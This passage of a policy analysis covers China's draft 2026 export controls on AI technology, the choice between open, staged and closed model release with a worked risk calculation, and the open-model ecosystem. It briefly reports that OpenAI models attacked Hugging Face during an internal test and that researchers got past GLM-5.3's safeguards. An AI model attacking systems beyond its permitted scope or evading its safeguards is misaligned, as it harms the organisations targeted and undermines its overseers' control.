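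The other worry is losing valuable technology to foreign companies. South Reviews, a Chinese magazine, links the new rules to Manus, an AI agent developed in China. Its makers moved to Singapore in 2025 and agreed to sell the company to Meta for over $2 billion. Beijing blocked the sale in April 2026, and Manus abandoned it in August. This helps explain why the new measures cover sales of companies and patents as well as models.

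Some Chinese scholars want firm limits on publishing weights. Huang Li proposes barring the release of any model whose weights could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or find flaws in computer systems. Applied literally, the condition about computer flaws would rule out most strong programming models, including GLM-5.3.

### From private talks to a public draft

In May, at a roundtable held by the intellectual property court of China's Supreme People's Court, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three levels of control. Developers of ordinary open models would only have to file paperwork. Frontier models would need a security assessment and face export controls. Developers would generally not publish technology central to national security.

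Chinese officials began private talks with companies in June, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*. In early July, Reuters reported that the Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, notes that the options went as far as barring public release. Officials at the meetings also suggested treating leaks of AI technology as a national security offence.

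On July 17, Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries must "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Webster cautions against reading this as a decision in favour of open weights, as some observers did, because Xi's next point was about keeping AI secure and controllable, and the phrase about openness goes back to a 2017 government plan, before modern language models existed. That caution looks right, since the Financial Times reported four days after the speech that the ministry was still consulting companies on tighter controls, according to Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026). Moonshot nevertheless published the weights of Kimi K3 on July 27.

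### What the October draft covers

In an October 16 notice, China's Commerce Ministry and science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's export control catalogue (商务部, 2026). Of these, 23 concern AI and the rest concern solar power and biomedicine. Under the proposal, companies could not export 14 of the 40 and would need a licence to export the other 26.

According to 华尔街见闻's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026), the banned AI technologies include systems that write malicious code and keep altering it, models trained on China's "core data" (a legal category for the data that matters most to national security), and powerful agents built mainly for defence and other sensitive state uses.

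Tools that help find software flaws are in the restricted class. So is the core technology of a large model that meets any one of three conditions, as Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV, and South Reviews both report:

- Its training took at least 10²⁶ operations.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks among the ten most capable models in the world.

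Kimi K3 and the largest Qwen3.8 model are over the size limit. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, is under it, but South Reviews ranks it in the top ten. Small models are far below the numerical limits. If Alibaba trained a 27-billion-parameter model on 36 trillion tokens, the number it used for Qwen3, training would take about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, or 6% of the compute limit. The ranking condition will be the hardest to apply, because testers disagree about the order and the rankings change with every major release.

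A model of any size would still be restricted if it was trained on "important data", a broader category than core data. The draft also restricts agent technology that can reliably break a job into 20 or more steps, or choose correctly among at least 200 tools. Those abilities depend on both the model and the software around it, so a developer may find it hard to tell whether the restriction covers publishing the weights alone.

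A Commerce Ministry spokesperson explained that the main test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. The effects differ a great deal from one kind of business to another:

| What a Chinese developer does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Sells foreigners access through an API, website or app | Outside the controls |
| Offers a model that is already public | Outside the controls |
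| Publishes a new model in the restricted class | Automatic licence |
| Runs a restricted model on its own cloud abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| Installs an unpublished restricted model on a foreign customer's servers | Ordinary licence |
| Exports a model trained on core data | Banned |

A company could therefore publish a restricted model to the whole world more easily than it could install the same model privately for one foreign bank. China's treatment of APIs also differs from what the US government did in June, when it stopped foreigners from using Claude Fable 5 through Anthropic's service. Chinese developers could keep selling API access to foreigners even if Beijing later stopped them from publishing weights.

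### Whether a new model needs a licence before upload

Until the revised catalogue takes effect, the notice requires companies to register exports of the listed technologies in advance, including licences for use abroad. Companies have to judge for themselves whether they are covered, as Moonshot would if it wanted to put the weights of a 3-trillion-parameter model on Hugging Face. On the registration form, they must enter the recipient, the destination and the expected value of the deal, so the form suits a sale much better than a free file that anyone can download.

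Once the catalogue is in force, whether companies can release weights abroad will depend on two provisions. One exempts technology already made public through open-source release or academic papers. The other gives automatic licences to companies that open-source AI technology. According to 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026), together they mean that models published in the past are exempt and future ones get an automatic licence.

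South Reviews interprets the rules more loosely, saying that a fully published model is in the public domain and the rules have no real effect on it. But its examples, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3, were all public before the draft appeared. The stricter reading also fits the wording better, because nobody would need an automatic licence to open-source a model if uploading it were enough to exempt it.

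Officials could read the rules more strictly for models that are good at hacking. Automatic licences apply to restricted technology, but companies cannot get a licence for banned technology. GLM-5.3 can turn a published security fix into a working attack in less than two days. If officials classed a general-purpose model with that skill as malicious-code technology, its developer could not lawfully publish it. The spokesperson's answers do not cover this case. Officials probably do not intend that result, since it would contradict their stated support for open source, but a developer's lawyers would want written confirmation. Yuyuan Tantian reports that lawyers who took part in the consultations are waiting for clearer operating guidance.

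So the developer of a very large or top-ranked model would need a licence before uploading it, and should get one almost at once. Most smaller models would not need one. Even with automatic licensing, officials would learn what a company is about to publish while they can still object. The spokesperson said companies could "basically" export as soon as they had filed, which leaves room for exceptions. Officials could also later end automatic licensing for one group of models without creating a new system.

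### What companies have done since

On October 22, Yuyuan Tantian, a state broadcaster's account, reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and had completed open releases and overseas licensing under the temporary rules. The broadcaster has an incentive to make the process look smooth, but Moonshot's behaviour supports the report. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on schedule, less than three weeks after the draft, although the model is well above the size limit.

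Commentators have interpreted the draft differently. CNAS introduced its October analysis, *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, by describing the draft as a potential shift away from Beijing's long support for open models. ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) concludes that Beijing wants to control how its technology spreads abroad, not keep it at home. The two views are compatible, because officials can approve every release this year while preparing to refuse one later.

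Public comments closed on November 15, but the temporary registration system continues until the revised catalogue takes effect. The final wording on open-source licences will therefore matter more than the end of the consultation.

### If releases continue

This is the most likely outcome over the next year. China is still short of chips and still wants foreign users, and its companies have just published large models under the temporary rules. The clearest signs would be a final catalogue that keeps automatic licences for open releases, and the release of weights for DeepSeek V5 and the next Kimi model within the usual two weeks of their announcement.

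### If the strongest models arrive late or not at all

Beijing could keep small models open and hold back the best ones, much as Chen proposed. This becomes more likely as open models get better at hacking. Zhipu's staged release of GLM-5.3 shows that a delayed release can still go ahead. Companies might start designing models with just under 2 trillion parameters, or offer their flagship models only through APIs.

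Chinese companies may also withhold weights for commercial reasons. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed, and Alibaba sells Qwen3-Max only through its API. According to Chinese press reports cited by Cheung and Wang, Alibaba's engineers wanted to release weights in full, while its managers cared more about API revenue. One closed flagship model is therefore weak evidence of a government order. If Moonshot, Zhipu and DeepSeek all delayed their largest models within a few months of each other but still published small ones promptly, government policy would be the better explanation.

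A delay would cost users less than its length suggests, because other developers would catch up in the meantime. On Raschka's index, Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag when it went on sale was about four months shorter than the lag of Amazon's Ergo at release. If Moonshot had to wait longer than that before publishing, an American model like Ergo would probably already be as good. (This is a rough estimate from only two models.)

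Beijing could also share weights selectively. The spokesperson promised extra support for technology exports between members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, so members might receive models that other countries could not download. But weights sent to 29 governments would be hard to keep secret.

### If releases stop

China is unlikely to stop all releases of weights abroad, because it would lose influence among the countries it has just recruited. Officials might change their minds if someone used a Chinese open model in a serious attack on Chinese systems. Two signs of a complete stop would be a final catalogue without the open-source provisions and unexplained failures to publish promised weights. The most important sign would be an end to new small models, since these pose little risk and fall far below the numerical limits.

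If Chinese releases stopped, the immediate loss would be moderate. If they had stopped in mid-October, Ergo might have been the best open model on December 3. That would have lengthened the lag by at most twelve weeks, and by less if an earlier Chinese model ranked between Ergo and Kimi K3.1 Pro. Other large alternatives are Meta's Muse Spark Open, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra and Mistral Large 4. Google's Gemma 4 and OpenAI's gpt-oss could replace smaller Qwen models for many users, and Olmo 3 and Apertus would suit researchers who also want the training data.

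The loss would probably grow over time. American developers who now adapt Chinese models would have to pay for pre-training themselves or find another base. The open letter Microsoft published calls for a strong American open ecosystem but does not commit the signatories to fund one. The best replacements come from a few companies, each of which could stop publishing weights for its own reasons. Gradient Flow advises anyone whose product depends on a Chinese open model to keep a backup provider and avoid building around a single model family. Keeping a backup costs little, but it offers protection only if the backup is not another company's version of Qwen.

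## Choosing between open, staged and closed release

Where the law allows publication, a developer still has to decide whether and when to publish a model, and who should get it first. In 2026, two companies made different choices about models with similar hacking ability. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to vetted partners in April, while Zhipu published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August, two weeks after announcing it. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 completed an attack in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, and Mythos Preview did so in 56, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public*.

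Timing explains part of the difference. Mythos Preview was the first model of its kind, while several closed models were better at hacking than GLM-5.3 by August.

### Six ways to release a model

| Option | What it gains | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Outsiders cannot misuse the model, and every other option stays available | Sales, outside testing and most public benefit |
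| API | Revenue, filters, bans and the power to fix or withdraw the model | Users' control over the model and their data |
| Access for vetted users | Defenders and researchers can use dangerous abilities before attackers can | Most people's access, and the cost of checking applicants |
| Staged release | Evidence from each step, and a chance to stop before the next | Time, and control too if the last step is publication |
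| Delayed weights | Time for tests and repairs, and a period without rival hosts | Early benefits for users, then the same control as immediate release |
| Immediate weights | The full benefit for users, researchers and hosts at once | All control, and any chance to learn from early use |

Keeping a model for internal use does not remove all the risk, since OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during an internal test.

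Developers often give vetted users more access than API customers. Baptista and Chen of Reuters describe Anthropic's Mythos as a version of Claude Fable 5 without its hacking safeguards. A developer could also let vetted researchers download weights, but one leak would make them public.

In a staged release, the developer looks at what happened at each step before deciding whether to take the next. A developer that merely delays the weights has mostly made the decision already if it announces the publication date in advance. Even a careful API stage shows only how customers use the model with its safeguards on, not what people will do after retraining it.

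### The Concordia AI and Zhipu framework

Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, and Zhipu published a framework for these decisions in November 2026. In it, Tse and colleagues judge a model on four factors:

- Deployment environment: where people will run the model, and who oversees them.
- Threat source: who or what could cause harm, from hostile users to honest mistakes.
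- Enabling capability: what the model can do once a skilled attacker has retrained it.
- Societal resilience: how well society can withstand the harm and recover from it.

A model crosses the danger threshold when the first three factors together exceed what the fourth can offset. There is no formula for this, and Tse and colleagues ask for a "holistic judgment". The same model could therefore be too dangerous in spring and acceptable by autumn if programmers had fixed enough flaws in between.

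The developer then puts the model in one of three zones:

| Zone | Risk | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Acceptable, even from versions without safeguards | Publishes the weights with documentation, and watches for problems |
| Yellow | Tolerable only with protective measures | Uses staged release, vetted access or an API while it evaluates publication |
| Red | Unacceptable | Suspends the release and re-evaluates the model |

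If a published model later turns out to belong in the red zone, the developer cannot recall its weights, so hosts, download sites and defenders have to limit the damage.

Many of the restrictions that make a yellow model tolerable stop working once the developer releases its weights. A developer should therefore release such a model only after it has become green, either because attackers can no longer restore the dangerous ability or because society is better protected. Tse and colleagues leave this condition implicit, so a developer could treat the yellow zone as just a waiting period.

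They also recommend testing a model again after any material change in its training, even if the base model is the same. For example, GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, but extra post-training raised its ExploitBench score from 24.4 to 54.4, according to Zhipu's model card, *GLM-5.3*.

### Why open models get a lower threshold

A closed developer can tolerate more dangerous abilities in a model because it can filter requests and ban customers. A developer that publishes weights gives them to everyone at once, from casual users to well-funded groups, and cannot exclude anyone. Tse and colleagues therefore want an open model to count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one.

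Suppose a closed model becomes too dangerous at 60 points on some test, and hostile fine-tuning typically adds 15 points (both numbers are invented). An open model that scores 45 at release could reach 60 after an attacker fine-tunes it, so the threshold for open models should be 45 or lower.

OpenAI made the same correction differently for gpt-oss. It fine-tuned the model as an attacker would, then compared the result with its usual "High" danger level. In the example, OpenAI would retrain the model that scored 45, get a score of 60 and compare that with the usual limit.

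OpenAI's method is better when a developer has the resources to use it, because it measures the effect of fine-tuning instead of guessing it. A developer that used both corrections in full would count that effect twice. Some extra margin still makes sense, since attackers with their own copy of the model can make as many attempts as they like without anyone noticing.

### The tiered proposal in *Beyond the Binary*

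In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) also argue that openness should depend on risk. Under their proposal, most models could stay fully open. If a model exceeds a danger threshold but would clearly benefit science, they would allow only vetted downloads and sandboxes. They accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any of these tiers, which would leave most of the world without those models.

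Özcan and colleagues would open a model only if there is credible evidence that its risks can be managed, and they want government safety institutes to develop the thresholds and test methods. The Concordia framework, by Tse and colleagues, instead leaves the judgement mainly to the developer, which may publish the model if it finds the risk acceptable.

Requiring evidence of safety protects the public better when tests miss a danger. But current tests are much better at revealing danger than at ruling it out, so a strong model might never qualify for release, even if it were harmless. Letting the developer decide avoids that problem, but the developer gains users by publishing. A reasonable compromise would be for the developer to run a worst-case test and for an outside institute to set the passing score in advance. Neither team proposes a score for open models.

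### How Zhipu released GLM-5.3

Zhipu had deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find software flaws, but its ability to exploit them grew faster than the company expected. These are the main dates:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Before August 14 | Universities and Chinese security companies tested the model |
| August 14 | Zhipu announced it, opened it to paying subscribers and promised the weights in about two weeks |
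| August 28 | Zhipu published the weights |
| September 17 | CAISI published its assessment |
| September 29 | Anthropic published its tests |

Tse and colleagues are only partly right that Zhipu released GLM-5.3 carefully in stages, first to vetted security partners, then more widely, and finally as open weights. The testers, who included Tsinghua University and the security company Qi An Xin, did have a head start, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026). But Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* and SiliconANGLE both reported at launch that the model was already available through Zhipu's coding subscription, which started at $18 a month. Zhipu planned to reserve the most sensitive hacking functions for verified users.

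The company kept to its schedule for releasing the weights. It had promised them in "about two weeks" and published them exactly 14 days later, although *GLM-5.3* (Cornelißen, 2026) says that the announced date passed without a release.

### What the delay achieved

Zhipu told users that it had added two weeks of safety evaluation because of the model's hacking ability, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that, as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had previously justified such a delay publicly on safety grounds. The delay is a useful precedent, though Concordia is not a wholly independent judge because it later wrote its framework with Zhipu.

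Zhipu's delay in releasing the weights was short. A month earlier, Moonshot had scheduled the release of Kimi K3's weights for 11 days after launch, according to UK AISI and CAISI. Zhipu waited only about three days longer, and the delay gave it two weeks in which no rival host could sell the model.

Cornelißen thinks outsiders cannot judge what Zhipu accomplished in that time, because they would need to compare the model before and after. The later evidence is discouraging, since Fasano and colleagues got past the published model's safeguards with simple techniques. Better safeguards would not have lasted long either, and Zhipu acknowledged at launch that it could not control how people modified the weights, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

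The licence adds one permanent restriction, which requires companies with more than $10 billion in annual revenue to pass Zhipu's security review before selling access to the model. This covers the largest cloud companies, which probably have the best security already, but does not stop criminals from running the model on rented servers.

Defenders got some benefit, because Zhipu began offering to scan open-source projects for flaws and everyone had two weeks' warning. But two weeks is very little time to repair thousands of flaws and get the updates to users. Anthropic's partners had about four months, from the announcement of Mythos Preview to that of GLM-5.3.

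A longer delay could also have produced better evidence. CAISI published its assessment 20 days after the weights came out, too late to influence the decision to release them. The British and American institutes had published their results for Kimi K3 four days before its weights were due, so testing before release is possible. If Zhipu had waited five weeks instead of two, and CAISI had tested the model during that time, Zhipu could have read the results before releasing the weights.

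The release also divided commentators. On August 17, Greg Brockman, president of Zhipu's competitor OpenAI, warned that open models this good at hacking would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a DeepLearning.AI article, suggests that the threat may be smaller than the alarm implies, because Kimi K3 had done badly on ExploitBench. But Kimi K3 is a poor guide to GLM-5.3, which scored 54.4 on that benchmark in Zhipu's tests, against Kimi's 32.2. The 50 successful attacks that Anthropic reported a month later support Brockman's concern about the model's ability, but not his prediction about the harm.

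The delay was therefore more useful as a precedent than as protection. A developer halting a staged release partway because of a bad result would be stronger evidence that staging works.

### A worked decision

A developer deciding whether to publish should count only the difference its decision makes. If another company will publish a comparable open model in four months anyway, the decision affects only those four months:

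net effect = months × (monthly benefit − monthly ordinary harm) − added chance of a catastrophe × its cost

Suppose that publishing brings $50 million of benefit and $20 million of ordinary harm, such as fraud, each month. Over four months, the net benefit is 4 × $30 million, or $120 million. Giving access only to vetted users brings $15 million of benefit and $2 million of harm a month, or $52 million net over the same period. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

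Suppose there is also a small chance that someone uses the model to cause a catastrophe costing $500 billion, and that vetted access carries one twentieth of that chance.

| Chance of catastrophe if published, over four months | Net effect of publishing | Net effect of vetted access |
|---|---|---|
| None | +$120 million | +$52 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | +$70 million | +$50 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | −$380 million | +$27 million |

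Publishing is better if the chance is below about 1 in 7,000, and worse than doing nothing if it is above about 1 in 4,200. The choice therefore depends on whether the chance is closer to 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000, which no existing test can determine.

A two-week delay like Zhipu's barely changes the result. It shortens the period from four months to three and a half, which at 1 in 1,000 lowers the loss from $380 million to about $333 million. A model that is too dangerous to publish today will still be too dangerous in two weeks unless defenders use the time well.

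Even four months may be an overestimate. Sixty-eight days after GLM-5.3's weights came out, Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is probably at least as good at hacking.

### Testing the calculation

In this calculation, the fact that someone else would publish anyway does not justify publishing, though developers often suggest it does. If the chance of a catastrophe is proportional to time, halving the period before the other release halves both the benefit and the harm. This makes the decision less important, but a bad release is still bad. If the chance is 1 in 1,000 over four months, publishing two months early would still lose $190 million.

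The harms and benefits may also be spread unevenly over time. Hacking is probably most dangerous soon after a release, before programmers have fixed the flaws that the new model can find, while businesses take longer to build useful products. If so, the four months in the example contain a disproportionate share of the harm, and waiting looks better than it does in the table.

A more serious objection is that a large enough imaginary disaster can outweigh any benefit. But an open model might also prevent a catastrophe, for example by helping a hospital network recover from an attack that closed models refuse to analyse. If publishing prevented catastrophes as often as it caused them, the last term would be zero. The developer therefore needs to estimate the net chance of catastrophe, based on a specific way that someone could cause the harm. In biology, where vaccines take years, even a very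 small net chance might justify withholding a model. In hacking, the decision depends much more on how quickly people can install patches.

The date of the next model is also uncertain, and publishing weights can bring it forward, because other developers can build on them and competitors that are losing users may publish sooner. Zhipu went back to publishing its best models after DeepSeek released R1. A developer that treats its competitors' plans as fixed will underestimate how much its own release can change them.

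### How the risk adds up

The calculation can be right for each developer and still give a bad result overall. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that six developers each publish one model, four months apart, and that each model raises the yearly chance of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Each developer expects the next one to publish in four months, so it counts only a third of a year's added risk, or about 0.03 percentage points.

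The six estimates add up to 0.2%, less than a third of the total chance over the two years. That total is about 0.7%, because the yearly chance rises from 0.1% after the first release to 0.6% after the last. If all six had held back, they would have avoided the whole 0.7%. The yearly chance also stays at 0.6% afterwards, even if nobody publishes again, because nobody can recall the models.

The same method undercounts benefits. Each developer counts only four months of useful work, although the series may have given schools and small companies years of cheap AI. Accumulating risk alone therefore doesn't show that publication should stop, but it does mean that someone has to compare the total benefit with the total risk. No developer does this when it judges its own model.

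Tse and colleagues recognise that small risks can compound, and ask developers to review regularly whether the trend should change their thresholds. That is sensible, but a developer that finds the total risk too high still faces the same choice about its next model, and holding back alone avoids only its own four months.

Moonshot's rule that open models should not advance AI's hacking abilities does not solve this either. If every open developer stayed three months behind the best closed models, open models would still become as dangerous as those closed models three months later.

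### Whether one developer's restraint matters

Özcan and colleagues give an example of how little one company's caution may achieve. In 2025, Anthropic warned that Claude Opus 4 might help people build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek's updated R1, which anyone could download, scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks that July. Those benchmarks did not measure weapons knowledge, but the comparison shows why a cautious open developer might expect to lose users without making anyone safer.

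Restraint achieves more when a developer is well ahead of other open developers, because they will take longer to release a comparable model. It can also influence competitors. Baptista and Chen noticed that Zhipu's plan to start with selected partners echoed the language of Anthropic's Project Glasswing. Anthropic's decision in April may therefore have made Zhipu a little more cautious in August, even though Zhipu opposed restricted access.

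To do much more than that, developers would have to coordinate on a shared test of dangerous ability and a limit on the total risk, not just on the risk each model adds. Özcan and colleagues think formal international standards would take too long and want the national safety institutes to agree on common methods first. They also suggest copying the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, whose scientific board regularly reviews advances in chemistry that could affect the Chemical Weapons Convention.

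An agreement to withhold open models would have to include every developer able to publish a comparable model soon. Only a handful of companies train open models near the frontier, which makes an agreement more feasible, but several are Chinese and others American. Outside testers would need the weights before publication to check each company's claims. Competition law would also have to allow such an agreement between rivals.

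The hardest part is deciding what to do when a model fails. British and American government bodies have called restricting the release of weights one of the strongest safeguards, but Zhang finds no clear mechanism for doing this. Many companies have promised to restrict models that cross their own danger thresholds, but nobody knows whether they would keep those promises under competitive pressure.

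Zhipu, Moonshot and DeepSeek could realistically start by using the same hacking test and each publishing the score above which it would withhold a model's weights. If one of them then withheld a model while the others released models that scored above the same threshold, voluntary coordination would clearly have failed.

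## Maintaining the community and its shared tools

Moonshot published Kimi K3 as 1.56 terabytes of weights. To use them, people need a site to download them from, software to run them, a licence they can rely on, instructions, and independent test results. They also need other people to compress the model, adapt it and deal with its faults. A closed developer's own staff do all of this, while an open developer leaves most of it to companies and volunteers it does not control.

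### What exists now

Most people download models from Hugging Face. In November 2026 it held 3 million public models, 1 million datasets and 1.5 million small applications, according to 凤凰网's account of the company's autumn report. Users had added about 2 million repositories in ten months, but software agents created roughly one in seven of September's new ones, so the site is growing faster than its community. Most models also get little use, with 85.6% having fewer than 200 lifetime downloads in the report's summer edition, according to 华尔街见闻.

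The software for running models is doing well. Hosts mostly use vLLM or SGLang, which serve many users at once. People who run models on their own machines often use llama.cpp, which reads the GGUF file format. They usually run quantised models, which store each weight in fewer bits. The number of repositories that declare GGUF support grew by 464% in the first seven months of 2026, compared with 21.5% for all model repositories.

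Developers of the leading models rarely publish GGUF files themselves, so outsiders make them. theCUBE Research's *State of Open Models in 2026* recommends that developers release official, signed versions at launch. It also recommends that companies test quantised copies separately, because the copies may behave differently from the original.

Documentation and testing are weaker. About half of the leading models on Hugging Face come with no information about the hardware used to train them. In Mozilla's September survey, 22% of respondents named a lack of specialised support as an obstacle, 18% had difficulty comparing models and 17% found the documentation insufficient. Government institutes test a few of the strongest models, but almost nobody independently tests the derivatives. Hugging Face closed its public leaderboard for open models in 2025.

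### What download counts can show

Hugging Face counts a download whenever a person or program requests a model's files, as Lambert and Brand (2026) explain in *The ATOM Report*. A company's test system that fetches a small model 50 times a day adds 18,250 downloads in a year, while a bank that saves one copy and uses it to serve a million customers adds one.

Much of the traffic is automatic. For example, the most downloaded model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, is a small model that converts text into numbers so that software can search by meaning. It was downloaded 1.55 billion times in seven months, or about 85 times a second, but only 5,156 users have ever "liked" it. Only one model was among both the 25 most downloaded and the 25 most liked.

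Counts of derivatives also vary by source. In March 2026, Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 Qwen derivatives, or over 200,000 including every model tagged "Qwen". In August its figure was 151,448, according to Constellation Research, while Alibaba told Fortune (2026) that there were more than 300,000. Alibaba also publishes Qwen on its own site, ModelScope, which Hugging Face's figures leave out.

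Download counts are therefore a poor measure of how many people use a model, but they are more useful for comparing similar models over time. Lambert and Brand found that download counts broadly agree with other evidence, such as traffic on OpenRouter. Across the about 1,500 language models they counted, Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads by March 2026, American models 723 million and European models 163 million.

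That lead comes largely from Alibaba's small models. When Lambert and Brand compared models only with others of similar size and age, OpenAI's larger gpt-oss model and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super reached 17 to 20 times the expected level.

### Who adapts models

*hf derivatives monthly*, a table on Hugging Face that probably dates from spring 2026, counts derivatives by the organisation that made the original. These are some of the largest groups:

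| Original developer | Country | Derivatives | Adapters | Fine-tuned models | Quantised copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (Qwen) | China | 134,553 | 94,320 | 28,908 | 9,564 |
| Google | United States | 74,703 | 38,865 | 32,433 | 3,187 |
| Meta | United States | 52,934 | 14,849 | 33,112 | 4,028 |
| Black Forest Labs (images) | Germany | 38,823 | 37,779 | 812 | 211 |
| OpenAI | United States | 16,596 | 3,592 | 12,304 | 672 |
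| Microsoft | United States | 16,501 | 4,029 | 10,815 | 1,507 |
| Mistral | France | 13,554 | 5,974 | 4,388 | 2,116 |
| DeepSeek | China | 7,439 | 2,100 | 3,131 | 1,748 |

An adapter is a small set of extra weights that people load alongside the original model. If W is a grid of weights in the original, the adapted model uses W + BA, where B and A are two much thinner grids. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, B might have 16 columns and A 16 rows, so together they would hold about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% of the 16.8 million in W. Adapters therefore take little compute to train and are easy to share, but they are useless without the exact model they were trained on.

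The four American companies in the table still have more derivatives in total than the two Chinese ones, because the table includes work from earlier years. But Chinese models were the basis for 70% of new language-model derivatives in February 2026, by Lambert and Brand's count, which leaves out quantised copies and models with five downloads or fewer. The share based on European models had fallen to 4%, from 58% in January 2024.

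Much of this work comes from people outside the big companies. Hugging Face reports that developers with no company or university behind them accounted for 17% of downloads before 2022 and 39% in 2025. It attributes this largely to individuals and small groups who quantise and adapt other people's models. One small group, Unsloth, publishes so many ready-to-use copies that it ranked third in August as a source of models for others to build on.

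### Why models are hard to repair

A programmer who finds a bug in llama.cpp can read the faulty code and propose a fix. A maintainer reviews and merges the change, and everyone who installs the next version gets it.

Errors in a model's weights are hard to isolate and fix. If a model recommends the wrong dose of a medicine, a vast number of weights contribute to that answer, and they also contribute to unrelated answers. Researchers can edit weights directly to change a single fact, but a long series of such edits damages the model, so the usual repair is more training. A reviewer can't read the resulting change to billions of numbers and can only test the new model, and the tests may miss whatever got worse.

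Combining repairs is also difficult. Suppose one weight starts at 0.50. One team's safety training moves it to 0.53, and another team's medical training moves it to 0.47. Adding both changes to the original gives 0.50, so the two repairs cancel out at that weight. Merging models sometimes works surprisingly well, but developers can't tell whether it has worked until they test the result.

Some faults are in the files released with the weights, and people can fix these much as they would fix a program. In January 2025, Unsloth found that Microsoft's Phi-4 had the wrong setting for the token that ends an answer, and published corrected files within days.

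Even after a successful repair, users may not switch to the new version. None of the 25 most downloaded models in the first seven months of 2026 came out that year, and 13 dated from 2022. Lambert (2026) notes in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* that many users set up an open model once and never replace it if it works well enough. They often have good reason, since switching means retraining any adapters and testing the whole product again.

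Customers of a closed model get every fix automatically, but they also get changes they did not want, such as the update that made GPT-4o too flattering. A hospital that has carefully tested one version of an open model can keep using that version, known faults included.

### Licences and changes of terms

Permissive licences ask very little of users. These are the main types, with examples mostly from Lambert's October lecture:

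| Licence | Examples | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| MIT | DeepSeek's models, GLM-5.2 | Keep the copyright notice |
| Apache 2.0 | Most Qwen models, gpt-oss, Gemma 4 | Keep the notices and mark changed files; contributors also license their patents |
| OpenMDW | Written by the Linux Foundation for weights, data and code together | Keep the notice |
| Company licences | Kimi K3, Muse Spark Open, GLM-5.3, Llama 4 | Vary: revenue thresholds, branding, banned uses or security reviews |

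Chinese developers have mostly chosen the simpler terms. Of the 178 Chinese models with over 20 billion parameters released in the first seven months of 2026, 81% carried an Apache or MIT licence. Of the American models that size, 29% carried one of those licences, 41% had custom terms, and 30% stated no licence.

A careful company is worse off with no licence than with a strict one, because it can't tell what it may do with the model. The Open Source Initiative's *State of the Source at ATO 2025* found that about half of all models have no licence. People who build on a model released under a company's own licence must pass on that licence's conditions, even if they call their version "open source".

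Developers can change licence terms between versions. Zhipu released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence in June 2026, and two months later required a security review before the largest companies could sell access to GLM-5.3. Google, by contrast, replaced the restrictive terms of its first three Gemma generations with Apache 2.0 for Gemma 4.

New terms generally do not affect copies that people already have under a permissive licence. Apache 2.0 grants rights that are "perpetual" and "irrevocable", and lawyers usually treat the MIT licence the same way, although it does not use those words. A large cloud company can therefore keep selling GLM-5.2. But if Zhipu fixes a fault only in GLM-5.3, the company must accept the new terms or repair the old model itself.

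Programmers' well-tested answer to this problem is to copy the last free version and develop it themselves. When the database company Redis tightened its licence in 2024, they did this, and the Linux Foundation took on the free copy, called Valkey. People can also copy and fine-tune GLM-5.2, but they can't rebuild it without the original data and training code. The Open Source Initiative similarly warns that the original developer's choices become defaults for everyone who builds on the weights.

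### What fully open projects pass on

If companies stopped publishing weights, people could keep adapting the old models for years. But the weights don't contain the knowledge needed to train a new one, such as how to mix and clean the data, how to tell early that a training run is going wrong, and what to do when it does.

Fully open projects publish how they built their models as well as the weights. Ai2 releases OLMo's data, code and intermediate versions, along with a tool that finds passages in the training data that match a model's answer. This makes it easier to trace a fault to its cause. The developers of Marin plan experiments in public threads on GitHub and leave the failed ones visible, which saves other teams from repeating them. The Swiss team behind Apertus has shown how to run such a project on a public supercomputer.

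Companies also share some knowledge. DeepSeek's papers describe its methods in enough detail for competitors to adopt them, and Lambert attributes much of the Chinese laboratories' success to building on each other's ideas. When Meta published the weights of its OPT models in 2022, it also released the logbook of its largest run, which recorded at least 35 manual restarts in two months. But a paper usually describes what worked in the end, while someone with the data and code can repeat the work, change one part and see what happens.

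Fully open projects would therefore be the best starting point for rebuilding open development, though well behind the state of the art. Lambert says businesses already lack good recipes for the later stages of training, which turn a model into a useful specialist. No fully open project has trained a model as large as Kimi K3, either. Marin is now training a model with 535 billion parameters, and the records from that run will matter more than the model's benchmark scores. It would be a bad sign if these projects began to withhold their data, or if Ai2 and the Swiss team finished no new model for two years. Governments and charities could prevent that by paying for permanent staff as well as computing time.

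### Dependence on one download site

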